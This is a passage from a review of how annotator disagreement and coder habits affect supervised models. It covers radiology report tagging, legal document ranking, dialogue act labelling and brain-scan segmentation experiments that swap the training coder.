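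The damage is limited for an algorithm that minimises 0–1 loss and separates the classes with a flat boundary. In the worst arrangement, the hard items lie in a band close to the true boundary, with a few easy positive items between the band and the boundary. If more of the hard items happen to be labelled negative than positive, the algorithm can lower its training error by moving the boundary to the far side of the band, which misclassifies the easy items in between. With 10,000 items, 1,500 of them hard, chance can easily produce a surplus of about 77 negative labels. The algorithm may therefore misclassify about that many of the 8,500 easy items, roughly 1 per cent. The surplus grows only with the square root of the number of items, so the percentage falls as the dataset grows.

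This proof treats the coder's labels on hard items as flips of a fair coin, which is a poor model of a coder with a style. If the coder calls 60 per cent of the hard items negative, the expected surplus of negative labels is 300, and the algorithm may misclassify up to 300 easy items, or 3.5 per cent of them. That percentage does not fall with more data, because the surplus grows in proportion to the dataset.

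Labeling hard items by the flip of a fair coin can still cause errors on easy items in the voted perceptron, an algorithm then common in language processing. It takes the training items one by one, moves its boundary after each mistake and classifies new items by a vote among all the boundaries it has used. Items far from the boundary move it further. If the hard items lie far out on the positive side, each one that the coder labels negative can move the boundary far into the easy positive items. In a simplified model of the algorithm, the boundary is badly placed about two thirds of the time, so the vote is wrong for a fixed share of easy items, however large the dataset. Perceptrons work well when labeling errors are spread evenly over all items, so the problem arises because the coder's inconsistent labels are concentrated among the hard ones.

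Discarding the items that coders disagree on removes only some of the hard ones. In a companion paper, *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) consider two coders who agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.8. The coders will agree on about half of the hard items by luck, so, with 95 per cent confidence, up to 125 of the 900 agreed items could be hard. Adding coders helps because five people rarely all agree by luck. If all five agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most about 5 per cent of those are likely to be hard, even though kappa may be only about 0.64.

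Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing models only on items that annotators agree on, so that labels chosen by guessing don't affect the score. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it would be a bad way to study what happens when someone else labels the test set, because it removes the items on which the two coders' styles differ.

### Agreement between coders as a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a model cannot agree with a coder more often than another coder does. *Rule Writing or Annotation* applied this assumption to the coders who label training data. Seven people marked noun phrases in 100 sentences, and their F1 scores against an existing reference ranged from 83.86 to 92.92. The paper treats each person's score as an effective upper bound for any system trained on that person's labels, and the trained systems came close to their coders' scores.

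Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the assumption that agreement between coders limits how well a system can score. They quoted six papers that stated it, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. In six other papers, they found 20 systems that scored higher than the coders' agreement. The median score of these systems was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75. For systems that scored below agreement, the median score was 0.587 and the median agreement was 0.765. In both groups, systems tended to do better where the coders agreed more.

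The search targeted systems that beat the coders, so it can't be used to estimate how common such systems are. The comparison between systems and coders is also unreliable because papers often report F1 for the system and kappa for the coders, and the two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided this problem by simulating coders and using the same measure for both comparisons. In the first experiment, each item was a single number drawn from a normal distribution. Two coders had the same probability of calling an item positive, and that probability rose smoothly with the number. Each coder labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the coders was 0.67, while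 the coders' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. If a model's F1 were also 0.58, comparing it with the coders' kappa of 0.16 would make the model appear much better than the coders.

The model does better because it always gives the more likely label, while both coders waver. In their second experiment, Richie and colleagues let the coders' thresholds differ. They also varied how consistent the coders were, how much the model's answers wavered and how much the coders relied on a second number that the model could not see. The model beat the coders' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. When its answers did not waver, it fell short only once, when the coders had the same threshold, were very consistent and relied heavily on the hidden number.

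The model's lead grew when the coders' thresholds differed more. This is partly explained by the fact that the model had learned from both coders and its score was the average of its agreement with each. The compromise cut-off in the severity task likewise agrees with each coder more often than the coders agree with each other. A model can match at most one of two coders on an item they disagree about, so if they agree on a share P of the items, its average accuracy against them cannot exceed (1 + P)/2. This limit is higher than many researchers assumed.

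With a single test coder, that limit no longer applies. In the matched setting, the ceiling depends only on how predictable the coder's own labels are. In the crossed setting, the coders' agreement is a rough guide to the best score that a model can reach by faithfully copying a consistent coder. Random slips can raise the model's score above the coders' agreement, as they did when A flipped a fifth of the labels. A score clearly above that agreement therefore suggests that some of the coders' disagreement is random.

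Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, are more suspicious of models that predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. They asked 58 people to choose between safe and risky payoffs and to make the same choices again a week or more later. The median kappa between a person's two sets of answers was 0.25. A baseline model had scored 0.43 and 0.51 on data from an earlier competition but scored only 0.23 on theirs, which suggested to them that it had overfitted. They may be right about that model, but a model can beat self-consistency without overfitting. In the first experiment by Richie and colleagues, the two coders follow the same rule, so they can equally stand for one person labelling everything twice. The kappa between their labels is 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the model.

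In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) estimated the highest achievable score on LVIS, a collection of photographs used to test object detection, by comparing two sets of annotations for 5,000 of its images. They put it between 62.63 and 67.52 out of 100. The best models were already near the top of this range, so the researchers concluded that models had enough capacity for the task. That conclusion is doubtful if some of the disagreements between the two sets were random, since a model can average those out.

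Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, accepts the finding of Richie and colleagues and starts from the spread of labels on each item. If 60 per cent of coders would choose the most common label for an item, no model can match a randomly chosen coder on it more than 60 per cent of the time. That percentage is hard to estimate when a text has only three or four labels. For a set of online comments labelled for emotion, estimates of the share of a classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38 per cent to an impossible 103 per cent, depending on the method. Inoshita claims only that the share is at least about 33 per cent.

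The assumption persists despite these objections. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers and argues that this "caps everything", because no judge can be validated without a reliable reference. But language models have started to exceed human agreement, the supposed ceiling. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the best model agreed with human labels 79.9 per cent of the time, while humans agreed with each other 79.2 per cent of the time. The difference is tiny, but a model at that level can still have room to improve.

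### Real coding errors compared with random noise

Many simulations imitate bad labelling by flipping labels at random. Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of noise with experts' errors in *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*. The brains of people with epilepsy produce brief spikes of activity between seizures. Doctors look for these spikes in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic field, to find where the seizures start. Three experts reviewed recordings in which earlier annotations marked 3,323 spikes. They rejected 1,229 of these, or 37 per cent, and added enough new ones to bring the total to 4,664. A neurologist labelled the recordings of ten other patients from scratch as a test set.

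Replacing the original training labels with the corrected ones barely changed the models' F1 on the test set, and the best model reached only 0.46. The researchers then corrupted the training labels at random, relabelling a share of the spikes as normal signal and an equal number of normal stretches as spikes. Performance fell sharply once they had corrupted more than 10 per cent. At 37 per cent, it was lower than with the original labels, even though the experts had also rejected 37 per cent of those.

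Mouches and colleagues concluded that the experts' errors were not random and that the wrongly marked stretches often resembled true spikes. A model can still learn what a spike looks like from such errors, although it may set a different threshold for what counts as one. Random flips put the spike label on stretches of signal that look nothing like a spike. Simulating a second coder with random noise can therefore exaggerate the damage to a model's accuracy and leave out the coder's habit that the model would have copied.

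This is consistent with Reidsma and Carletta, whose network performed well despite random slips. The network had about 400 training examples for each value of its single feature, which is plenty for slips to average out. The MEG models had to find rare events in signals from 275 sensors.

The 37 per cent figure is uncertain because the reviewers saw the spikes that a model had detected, which Mouches and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them. The model's F1 was 0.23 against the original labels and 0.42 against the reviewed ones. If the reviewers wrongly rejected some genuine spikes, the original labels were better than they seemed. The neurologist who labelled the test set was also one of the three reviewers, and all three had learned to detect spikes from the same expert. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the training and test coders have different habits.

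More realistic simulations still depend on assumptions about people. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) simulated coders who disagree mostly near the boundary between classes, and left open whether real coders do so. Reidsma and Carletta chose how often their coder would overuse a label, and Richie and colleagues chose how far apart their coders' thresholds would be. These choices can reverse a result, since at the same kappa the usual test score can be too low if the errors are random and too high if they follow a habit. Simulations cannot measure how regular the differences between real coders are, so researchers have to train models on one person's labels and test them on another's.

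## Text experiments that swap the training coder

To test their claim, Marcheggiani and Sebastiani (2015) trained models on one Rome radiologist's markings and scored them against the other's. Coder 1, who marked less, had worked alone on 191 of the 500 mammography reports, and Coder 2, who marked more, had worked alone on 190. Both had independently marked the remaining 119, with a kappa of 0.742. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani trained on these shared reports, which Esuli and colleagues had used for testing, because the two sets of markings provided two versions of one training set that differed only in who had marked it.

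They trained one model on each version and scored both models on Coder 1's 191 reports, then did the same with Coder 2's 190. Each comparison therefore changes only the training coder. Both models trained on the same reports, so the number and difficulty of those reports can't explain a difference in scores.

They repeated this with two learning algorithms, conditional random fields (CRF) and hidden Markov support vector machines (SVM). Both label the words of a text as a sequence, so the label for one word can depend on its neighbours. For each word, the algorithms received the word itself and its stem, part of speech, first and last letters, capitalisation and rough position in the report.

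| Test coder | Algorithm and F1 average | Matched F1 | Crossed F1 | Loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | CRF, micro | 0.783 | 0.765 | 2.3% | 0.0859 |
| Coder 1 | CRF, macro | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.9% | 0.6207 |
| Coder 1 | SVM, micro | 0.820 | 0.786 | 4.1% | 0.0001 |
| Coder 1 | SVM, macro | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.7% | 0.5040 |
| Coder 2 | CRF, micro | 0.808 | 0.733 | 9.3% | 0.0001 |
| Coder 2 | CRF, macro | 0.752 | 0.654 | 13.0% | 0.0001 |
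| Coder 2 | SVM, micro | 0.817 | 0.733 | 10.3% | 0.0001 |
| Coder 2 | SVM, macro | 0.754 | 0.625 | 17.1% | 0.0001 |

In all eight comparisons, the model scored higher when the test coder had also labelled its training data. The comparisons share the same two coders and the same reports, so they are much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments. The losses in the table are percentages of the matched score. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani divided by the crossed score instead, which makes the largest loss 20.64 per cent.

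The p-values come from an approximate randomisation test, which repeatedly shuffles outputs between the two models and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. All four losses against Coder 2 are statistically significant, but only one of the four against Coder 1 is. Some passages of the paper reverse these results, though its tables and conclusions agree. The test covers only these two radiologists, so even a tiny p-value doesn't show how large the loss would be with a different pair.

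The results also contain some evidence of copying. On Coder 1's test reports, switching to Coder 2's training labels lowered precision and raised recall. The model must have marked more words, because it found more of Coder 1's words but those words made up a smaller share of everything it marked. On Coder 2's test reports, switching to Coder 1's training labels lowered recall a great deal and left precision about the same, so the model must have marked fewer words. In both cases the amount marked moved toward the training coder's habit. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani did not report the length of the passages the models marked, which would have been a more direct check.

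### Mixing the two coders' labels

Marcheggiani and Sebastiani also tested mixtures between the matched and crossed extremes. They replaced the test coder's training labels with the other coder's in steps of 10 per cent of the reports, chosen at random, and repeated each step ten times. In the 2014 version of their paper, which used the same procedure, the kappa between the original and the mixed training set fell almost in a straight line, from 0.971 after the first step to 0.861 when half the reports had the other coder's labels and 0.742 when all of them did. Accuracy also fell as that share grew, with some fluctuation.

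A hospital may know how often its junior staff agree with the senior expert who would ideally do the labelling. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani hoped that such a hospital could use their results to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by having the junior staff do it instead.

A mixed training set, however, is a poor model of training on a single junior coder's labels. When Coder 1 and Coder 2 each label half the reports, each coder's habits appear in only half of them. A single junior coder whose kappa with the expert is 0.861 might have one mild habit that shows up in every report. In the severity task, a model that minimises 0–1 loss uses the first coder's cut-off until the second coder supplies more than half of the labels, then switches entirely to the second coder's. The same kappa could therefore accompany no drop in performance with a mixed training set and a clear drop with a single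 coder.

An organisation with labels from two coders may not need to choose between them. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani cite an experiment on biomedical texts by Haddow and Alex (2008), in which training on both coders' versions at once gave higher accuracy than using one version or reconciling the two.

### Why the loss was larger against Coder 2

The microaveraged CRF scores can be split into two effects. Matched models scored 0.0465 higher on average than crossed models, and models trained on Coder 2's labels scored 0.0285 higher on average than models trained on Coder 1's, whoever labelled the test set. Switching from the matched to the crossed model therefore lowers the score by 0.018 on Coder 1's test reports, where the effects partly cancel, and by 0.075 on Coder 2's, where they add up.

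With macroaveraged F1, the advantage of Coder 2's labels is almost as large as the advantage of matching (0.046 versus 0.052 for the CRF models, and 0.062 versus 0.067 for the SVM models). Marcheggiani and Sebastiani had expected matching to raise accuracy however reliable the coders were, and it did. But Coder 2's labels were also better training data, especially for the rarer concepts.

Marcheggiani and Sebastiani attribute this to Coder 2 marking more than Coder 1. A model that copies Coder 2's habit produces extra false positives, which lower precision, but finds more of the words that the test coder marked, which raises recall. A model that copies Coder 1 misses words that Coder 2 marked, without gaining precision.

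This can't be the whole explanation, because F1 weights the two kinds of error equally. Suppose Coder 1 marks 90 words and Coder 2 marks the same 90 plus 30 more. This is roughly the real difference, since Coder 2 marked more and longer passages, totalling about a third more words. Scored against Coder 1, a perfect copy of Coder 2 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75. Swapping the coders swaps these two values, so F1 is 0.857 either way. If the models had copied their coders perfectly and the test reports had been the same, the losses would therefore have been equal.

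The explanation works better if the models mark less than their training coders do. This is plausible, because most words in a report carry no mark for a given concept, and a model that is unsure about a word will often do best to leave it unmarked. Suppose that each model misses a third of the words its coder marks, spread evenly, and adds none of its own:

| Training coder | Words marked by the model | F1 against Coder 1 | F1 against Coder 2 |
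|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Coder 2 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The loss from crossing is now 0.09 against Coder 1 and 0.13 against Coder 2. Training on Coder 2's generous marking partly offsets the model's tendency to mark too few words, while training on Coder 1's sparing marking adds to it. The rise in recall on Coder 1's reports fits this account, since it could happen only if the matched model had been missing some of the words Coder 1 marked.

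Even so, the effect is too small to explain the microaveraged CRF scores, in which the loss against Coder 2 was about four times the loss against Coder 1. To produce that ratio in this example, the models would have to miss about four fifths of their coders' words, and their matched F1 would be about 0.33 instead of roughly 0.8.

Coder 2 may also have been more self-consistent. To check, Marcheggiani and Sebastiani ran 20-fold cross-validation on the 119 reports that both coders had marked, using each coder's annotations separately. Coder 2's annotations gave higher scores with both algorithms. Microaveraged F1 was 0.838 for Coder 2 and 0.829 for Coder 1 with CRF, and 0.850 and 0.842 with SVM. Macroaveraged F1 was 0.771 for Coder 2 and 0.735 for Coder 1 with CRF, and 0.787 and 0.737 with SVM. Since both coders had marked the same reports, the researchers concluded that Coder 2 applied a more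 regular rule.

A difference in how much the coders marked could produce a gap like this even if they were equally consistent. F1 doesn't count words that both the coder and the model leave unmarked, so the same number of errors lowers the score less when the coder marks more. If a coder marks 90 words and a model misses 15 of them and adds 15 others, its F1 is 0.83. If the coder marks 120 words and the model makes the same number of each error, its F1 is 0.875. Asking each radiologist to mark some reports twice would have measured self-consistency more directly.

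Averaged over the two training coders, microaveraged F1 was higher against Coder 1's test labels than against Coder 2's: 0.774 versus 0.771 for CRF, and 0.803 versus 0.775 for SVM. If Coder 1 had been much more erratic, both models should also have scored lower against Coder 1's labels. Only the macroaveraged CRF score was clearly lower.

That comparison is not conclusive either, because the two coders' test sets contain different reports. One set may have been easier, or may have contained more of the passages on which the coders differ. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani could have avoided this problem by training on most of the reports that both coders had marked and scoring the models on the rest against each coder's annotations. This would have shown whether the asymmetry remains when the test reports are the same.

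They cautiously suggested that an organisation using a substitute coder should discourage under-marking more than over-marking. If the models' own tendency to under-mark is part of the cause, it may be simpler for a developer to keep the substitute's labels and lower the confidence threshold at which the model marks a word.

### The earlier version found no significant loss

In 2014, Marcheggiani and Sebastiani had drawn a different conclusion from the same reports, writing that learning technology seemed "robust to the use of training data of suboptimal quality". This earlier version of the study used only the CRF algorithm and scored words without the gaps between them. Training on the other coder's labels lowered F1 by 0.6 per cent (micro) and 3.2 per cent (macro) when Coder 1 had labelled the test set. The loss was again larger when Coder 2 had labelled it, at 5.0 and 7.4 per cent.

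They called the system robust because the losses were fairly small and a Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test found no significant difference (p = 0.895 and 0.659). That test assumes independent samples, but both models had marked the same reports, so it could easily miss a small but consistent difference. Failing to detect a loss is also not evidence that there was none. The 2015 version used a randomisation test instead, which suits F1 better, and dropped the claim of robustness.

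The two versions are hard to compare in other ways. The matched CRF score against Coder 2 rose from 0.617 in 2014 to 0.808 in 2015, and neither version explains why. Counting the gaps between words is unlikely to account for it, because most passages are long and the gaps inside them carry the same marks as the words. The 2014 paper also gives an average loss of 6.87 per cent in macroaveraged F1, but the scores it lists for the two coders imply about 5.3 per cent.

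Marcheggiani and Sebastiani were surprised by the small losses, because an earlier study of text classification by Esuli and Sebastiani had found very large losses from small amounts of artificial noise. They suspected that artificial noise was a poor model of a real second coder. The later MEG experiment supports this, because random flips did more damage there than a similar number of experts' errors.

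### Legal documents: classification and ranking

The size of the loss also depends on how people use a model's output. In e-discovery, a program trained on example documents can sort the rest into relevant and irrelevant, or rank them so that lawyers read the most promising first. Webber and Pickens compared these two uses in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*. They trained classifiers on labels from either the authoritative assessor or an alternative one, and scored them all against the authoritative assessor's judgements.

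Training on an alternative assessor's labels significantly reduced the accuracy of the sorting but harmed the ranking less. To find the same number of relevant documents, a reader would have to go 25 per cent further down the list on average than with the authoritative assessor's training labels, for example through about 1,250 documents instead of 1,000.

A difference in strictness between coders harms classification but not necessarily ranking. In the severity task, a model with coder A's cut-off misclassifies 10 per cent of coder B's items. If the model instead ranks items by severity, training on A's or B's labels gives the same order, with everything B calls positive first. The extra 25 per cent suggests that the assessors differed in more than strictness, for instance over which kinds of document were relevant, or that random errors in the training labels distorted the order.

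Webber gave a similar explanation to Ralph Losey, a lawyer who reported it in *Less Is More* (2013) on the e-Discovery Team blog. A trainer's mistakes may do little harm if the documents wrongly marked as relevant happen to use similar vocabulary to the truly relevant ones. Such mistakes weaken the link the model learns between important terms and relevance, but those terms may still carry enough weight for the ranking to work.

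Marcheggiani and Sebastiani are probably wrong to describe the assessors in this experiment as an expert and a junior. The experiment reused relevance judgements that the researcher Ellen Voorhees had studied, according to a comment, evidently by Webber, on Losey's previous post in the series, also from 2013. The judgements appear to come from TREC-4, one of a series of evaluations of search systems. According to a slide from NIST, the US standards agency that organises the evaluations, one primary and two secondary assessors judged each TREC-4 topic, and 14 assessors took part in all. "Authoritative" would then refer to the primary assessor for a topic, and someone could be primary for one topic and secondary for another.

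If so, the experiment is better evidence for matching than Marcheggiani and Sebastiani realised, because the loss did not depend on a difference in rank. But it tested matching in only one direction, since the primary assessors' judgements were always the standard for scoring. Scoring against the secondary assessors' judgements as well would show whether the primary assessors simply produced better training data.

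According to the same comment, the documents were not very typical of e-discovery, and alternative assessors might still save money overall if they cost less than the authoritative one, despite the additional reading. Another comment on the post cites three further studies of training errors in document review and describes the effect of those errors as "not much".

Pickens raised a related problem in the comments. Losey had argued that experts should train the software because other reviewers are too inconsistent, and he hoped that data from a study of real litigation at the software company Oracle might prove it. Pickens noted that contract lawyers, who do routine review work, seemed to have helped set the correct answers in that study. If their judgements are too unreliable for training, it is hard to see how those judgements could show that experts train better. If the matching argument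 is right, such a test would favour whichever trainer judged most like the contract lawyers. Losey replied that he did not know the details of the Oracle review, and that the contract lawyers had not necessarily made the final decisions.

### Three coders and the word "yeah"

Reidsma and op den Akker (2008), in *Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations*, used three coders, DH, S9 and VK, which allows three pairs to be compared instead of one. The coders labelled utterances beginning with "yeah" as assessments, backchannels (signals that the person is listening), pieces of information or something else. The utterances came from recorded meetings where groups of four people designed a television remote control. On a meeting that all three coders labelled, agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) between 0.36 and 0.45 for each pair.

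The researchers trained a decision tree on each coder's labels and tested each tree on separate utterances labeled by the three coders. The scores are percentages of correct labels.

| Training coder | Training utterances | Tested on DH | Tested on S9 | Tested on VK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DH | 3,585 | 69 | 64 | 52 |
| S9 | 1,753 | 59 | 68 | 48 |
| VK | 3,500 | 63 | 57 | 66 |

Each coder's test utterances are different, so the fair comparisons are again within a column. The matched model has the highest score in every column, by 4 to 18 percentage points. This is true even for S9, whose model had about half as many training examples as the other two.

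The losses were largest on VK's utterances, perhaps because VK labelled 23 per cent of utterances "other", compared with 9 per cent for DH and 10 per cent for S9. A model that has rarely seen this label in training will rarely output it, so it will miss many of the utterances VK labelled "other". Reidsma and Carletta had simulated this kind of regular preference for one label.

However, the coders mostly labelled different utterances, so part of the advantage of matching may come from similarities in the material. DH's training examples may resemble DH's test examples because they come from the same meetings or speakers, and VK's frequent use of "other" could also reflect the conversations that VK happened to label. The Rome experiment doesn't have this problem, because both versions of its training set contain the same reports. But Reidsma and op den Akker's design lets researchers compare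 coders who have labelled few items in common, which is the usual situation in a large collection.

They call a classifier a "subjective entity" if it has learned from subjective labels without any allowance for the coders' systematic disagreements, and they recommend treating its output like another person's opinion. To use the three coders' labels without adopting any one coder's habits, they also trained a separate classifier on each coder's labels, this time with a different algorithm, and combined the three into a voting classifier. It gives a label only when all three classifiers agree. Otherwise it outputs "unknown", which always counts as an error.

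On all 4,179 test utterances, the voting classifier was right 43 per cent of the time. The three separate classifiers scored between 57 and 63 per cent, and a classifier trained on everyone's labels together scored 67 per cent. When the voting classifier did give a label, it was more precise than the classifier trained on everyone's labels, at 73 against 66 per cent for assessments, 60 against 50 per cent for information, and only 71 against 69 per cent for backchannels. Judging by these figures, it labelled roughly six utterances in ten. It almost never used "other", finding less than 5 per cent of those utterances.

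Reidsma and op den Akker suggest that the voting classifier captures what the coders' ideas of the categories have in common. If so, it should mostly label utterances on which the coders themselves would agree, and they note that a small amount of data labelled by several coders would be enough to check this. The rise in precision alone doesn't establish that they are right, because three classifiers trained on separate portions of one coder's labels would also tend to agree on easy utterances, and labelling only those would raise precision too. Comparing the two kinds of vote would show how much of the gain comes from using different coders.

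### Swapping who supplies the inputs

A more recent experiment resembles these grids but swaps the annotators who supply the classifier's inputs, not the coders who supply its labels. In *EduBehaviors*, Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) classified what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as restating a pupil's words or pressing for reasoning. Their five annotators are the language models GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each one judged whether 103 simple statements, such as "The utterance contains a question", were true of each of 14,341 teacher utterances. A logistic regression then used these true-or-false answers and the presence of 100 common words to predict the category that human experts had assigned.

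The researchers fitted a classifier to each language model's answers and applied it, unchanged, to the other models' answers. Macroaveraged F1 varied considerably between pairs and stayed high between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose answers agreed most closely. But the language models supplied only the inputs, and the human experts always supplied both the training and test labels. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the measurement of the inputs changes, but doesn't test whether a classifier copies the person who labeled its training data.

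A classifier can adapt to regularities in its inputs as well as its labels. If one language model often answers "true" where another answers "false", weights that suit the first model's answers may not suit the second's. But matching the source of the inputs made almost no difference in a study by Bernado and colleagues. They trained compact models to imitate the answers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then used the compact models to process 495 further lessons. On those lessons, a classifier fitted to the compact models' own answers had a macroaveraged F1 of 0.584. Classifiers fitted to the original answers scored 0.578 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.587 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

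The compact models are a closer parallel to the other experiments because they learned labels that particular annotators had assigned. On the statements derived from the lesson transcripts, their median alpha with the two language models was 0.60, while the two language models had a median alpha of 0.69 with each other. In the simulations by Richie and colleagues, a model usually agreed with its coders more than the coders agreed with each other, but it could agree with them less when they used information it did not have. That was the case here, because the language models labeled each utterance with the whole lesson as context, whereas the compact models received only the utterance.

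## Image experiments that swap the training coder

To measure a tumour or a bleed in a scan, someone has to decide which pixels belong to it, or which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) if the scan covers a volume. This is called segmentation. The coder usually draws an outline, and everything inside it counts as part of the tumour or bleed.

An outline marks thousands of voxels as inside or outside a lesion, so a coder's habits affect its size. Suppose one coder traces the edge of a spherical lesion with a radius of 10 voxels, and another always draws the line one voxel further out. The second outline encloses 33 per cent more volume, and the Dice score between the two is 0.86. On a lesion with a radius of 3 voxels, the same habit adds 137 per cent, and the Dice score is 0.59.

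Agreement between real coders varies widely from image to image. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) compared different people's outlines of skin lesions in 2,394 images. The average Dice score between people was above 0.90 for 818 images but 0 for 23.

### Two sets of outlines for the same brain scans

In *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (2019), Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment that Marcheggiani and Sebastiani had run on mammography reports, but with brain scans. They took two collections in which every scan had two sets of outlines, and trained identical networks on each set of outlines.

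The first collection contains 21 MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that causes lesions in the brain. Two coders outlined the lesions, one with four years' experience of this work and the other with ten. The second collection contains CT scans of 28 patients with bleeding in the brain. An experienced radiologist outlined each haemorrhage by hand and also with a semi-manual tool, which generates an outline that the user corrects with mouse clicks. The haemorrhage experiment therefore changes the drawing method but apparently keeps the same coder.

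The networks were 3D U-Nets, a common design for segmentation. Shwartzman and colleagues trained each one several times from different random starting points and averaged the outputs, so that a lucky start would not affect the comparison.

| Scans | Training outlines | Dice against first set | Dice against second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | First set (junior coder) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| MS | Second set (senior coder) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
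| Haemorrhage | First set (by hand) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Haemorrhage | Second set (semi-manual) | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For each set of test outlines, the matched network scored higher, by between 0.06 and 0.10. When the junior coder's outlines were the test, the network trained on the senior coder's outlines scored 0.72 and the one trained on the junior coder's scored 0.82, even though the senior coder had six more years of experience. The two matched MS scores are equal, so there is no sign that the senior coder's outlines were easier to learn, as Coder 2's markings in Rome seemed to be.

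Shwartzman and colleagues' scores show that the choice of coder matters, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that a coder's expertise directly influences a network's results. Any two coders with different habits could produce the same pattern, and it also appeared in the haemorrhage outlines, where the coders had no obvious difference in seniority.

The two MS coders had a Dice of 0.73 with each other, so the crossed networks agreed with the other coder about as well as their own training coder did. The two sets of haemorrhage outlines had a Dice of 0.83 with each other, slightly above the crossed networks' scores.

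The two MS coders followed the same written protocol, so different instructions do not explain the gap between them. In *Evaluating White Matter Lesion Segmentations with Refined Sørensen-Dice Analysis*, Carass, Roy and colleagues (2020) compared the same two people on 61 other scans. The senior coder marked 8,514 lesions where the junior coder had marked nothing, while the junior coder marked only 388 that the senior coder had not. About three quarters of the senior coder's extra lesions were 10 cubic millimetres or smaller. Ignoring lesions below that size raised the average Dice only from 0.599 to 0.603, so the coders must also have disagreed a great deal about larger lesions.

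### The 21 scans came from five patients

The MS scores have a weakness that the haemorrhage scores do not, because at least one patient's scans were split across the training, validation and test sets. According to *Longitudinal multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation data resource* (Carass, Roy and colleagues, 2017), the 21 scans come from only five patients, four with four scans each and one with five, taken about a year apart. Shwartzman and colleagues used 11 scans for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing, and no combination of whole patients adds up to 11 scans. They do not mention separating patients.

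A lesion can look much the same a year later, so a network may have been trained on a lesion that also appears in the test set, along with the same coder's outline of it. That would raise the matched scores more than the crossed ones and exaggerate the loss from crossing. Repeated scans of one patient are also not independent, which makes the statistical test for the MS scans (p = 0.001) look stronger than it is. The haemorrhage scans come from 28 different patients, so the losses of 0.06 and 0.08 there are more reliable evidence.

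### Adding a few outlines from the other source

Experts' outlines are expensive, so Shwartzman and colleagues also tested how much a few would help. They trained on all of the first set's outlines plus some or all of the second set's.

| Scans | Second-set outlines added | Dice against first set | Dice against second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | 0 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| MS | 4 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| MS | 5 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
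| MS | 11 (all) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemorrhage | 0 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Haemorrhage | 5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Haemorrhage | 6 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Haemorrhage | 8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Haemorrhage | 16 (all) | 0.86 | 0.82 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different scores, which make a small share of expert outlines look more effective.

Four of the senior coder's outlines raised the score against that coder from 0.74 to 0.77, more than a third of the way to the matched score of 0.82. Shwartzman and colleagues concluded that a small portion of an expert's work is enough to influence a network. The gain was smaller on the haemorrhage scans, where five semi-manual outlines raised the score against the semi-manual set by 0.01 and lowered the score against the hand-drawn set by 0.04.

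The network's score against the first set of outlines dropped with the first few additions from the second set, then recovered as more were added. If the network simply blended the two habits, each further addition should have lowered that score. Scores varied between scans with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.10, so chance may explain some of this pattern.

The MS network trained on all the outlines from both sets averaged 0.795 over the two coders, compared with 0.78 for the network trained on the junior coder alone and 0.77 for the one trained on the senior coder alone. Training on both coders may therefore suit a hospital that does not know whose judgement will count, although the resulting network scores lower against either MS coder than a network trained on that coder alone.

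### Networks differ more consistently than their coders

Copying can also be tested without Dice, by adding up the marked voxels in each scan and comparing the total lesion volumes. The junior coder marked a smaller volume than the senior coder in 15 of the 21 MS scans, and the network trained on the junior coder marked a smaller volume than the network trained on the senior coder in 20. For haemorrhages, the hand-drawn outlines had the larger volume in 27 of 28 scans, and the network trained on them marked the larger volume in all 28.

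This is the amplification expected when a network chooses the most likely label for each voxel. The counts show that the difference became more regular, but not that it became larger. If the differences in volume follow a normal distribution, the count could rise from 15 to 20 scans with no change in the average difference, provided the scan-to-scan variation shrank to about a third of its original size. Shwartzman and colleagues say the differences between the haemorrhage networks were also larger, but give no averages.

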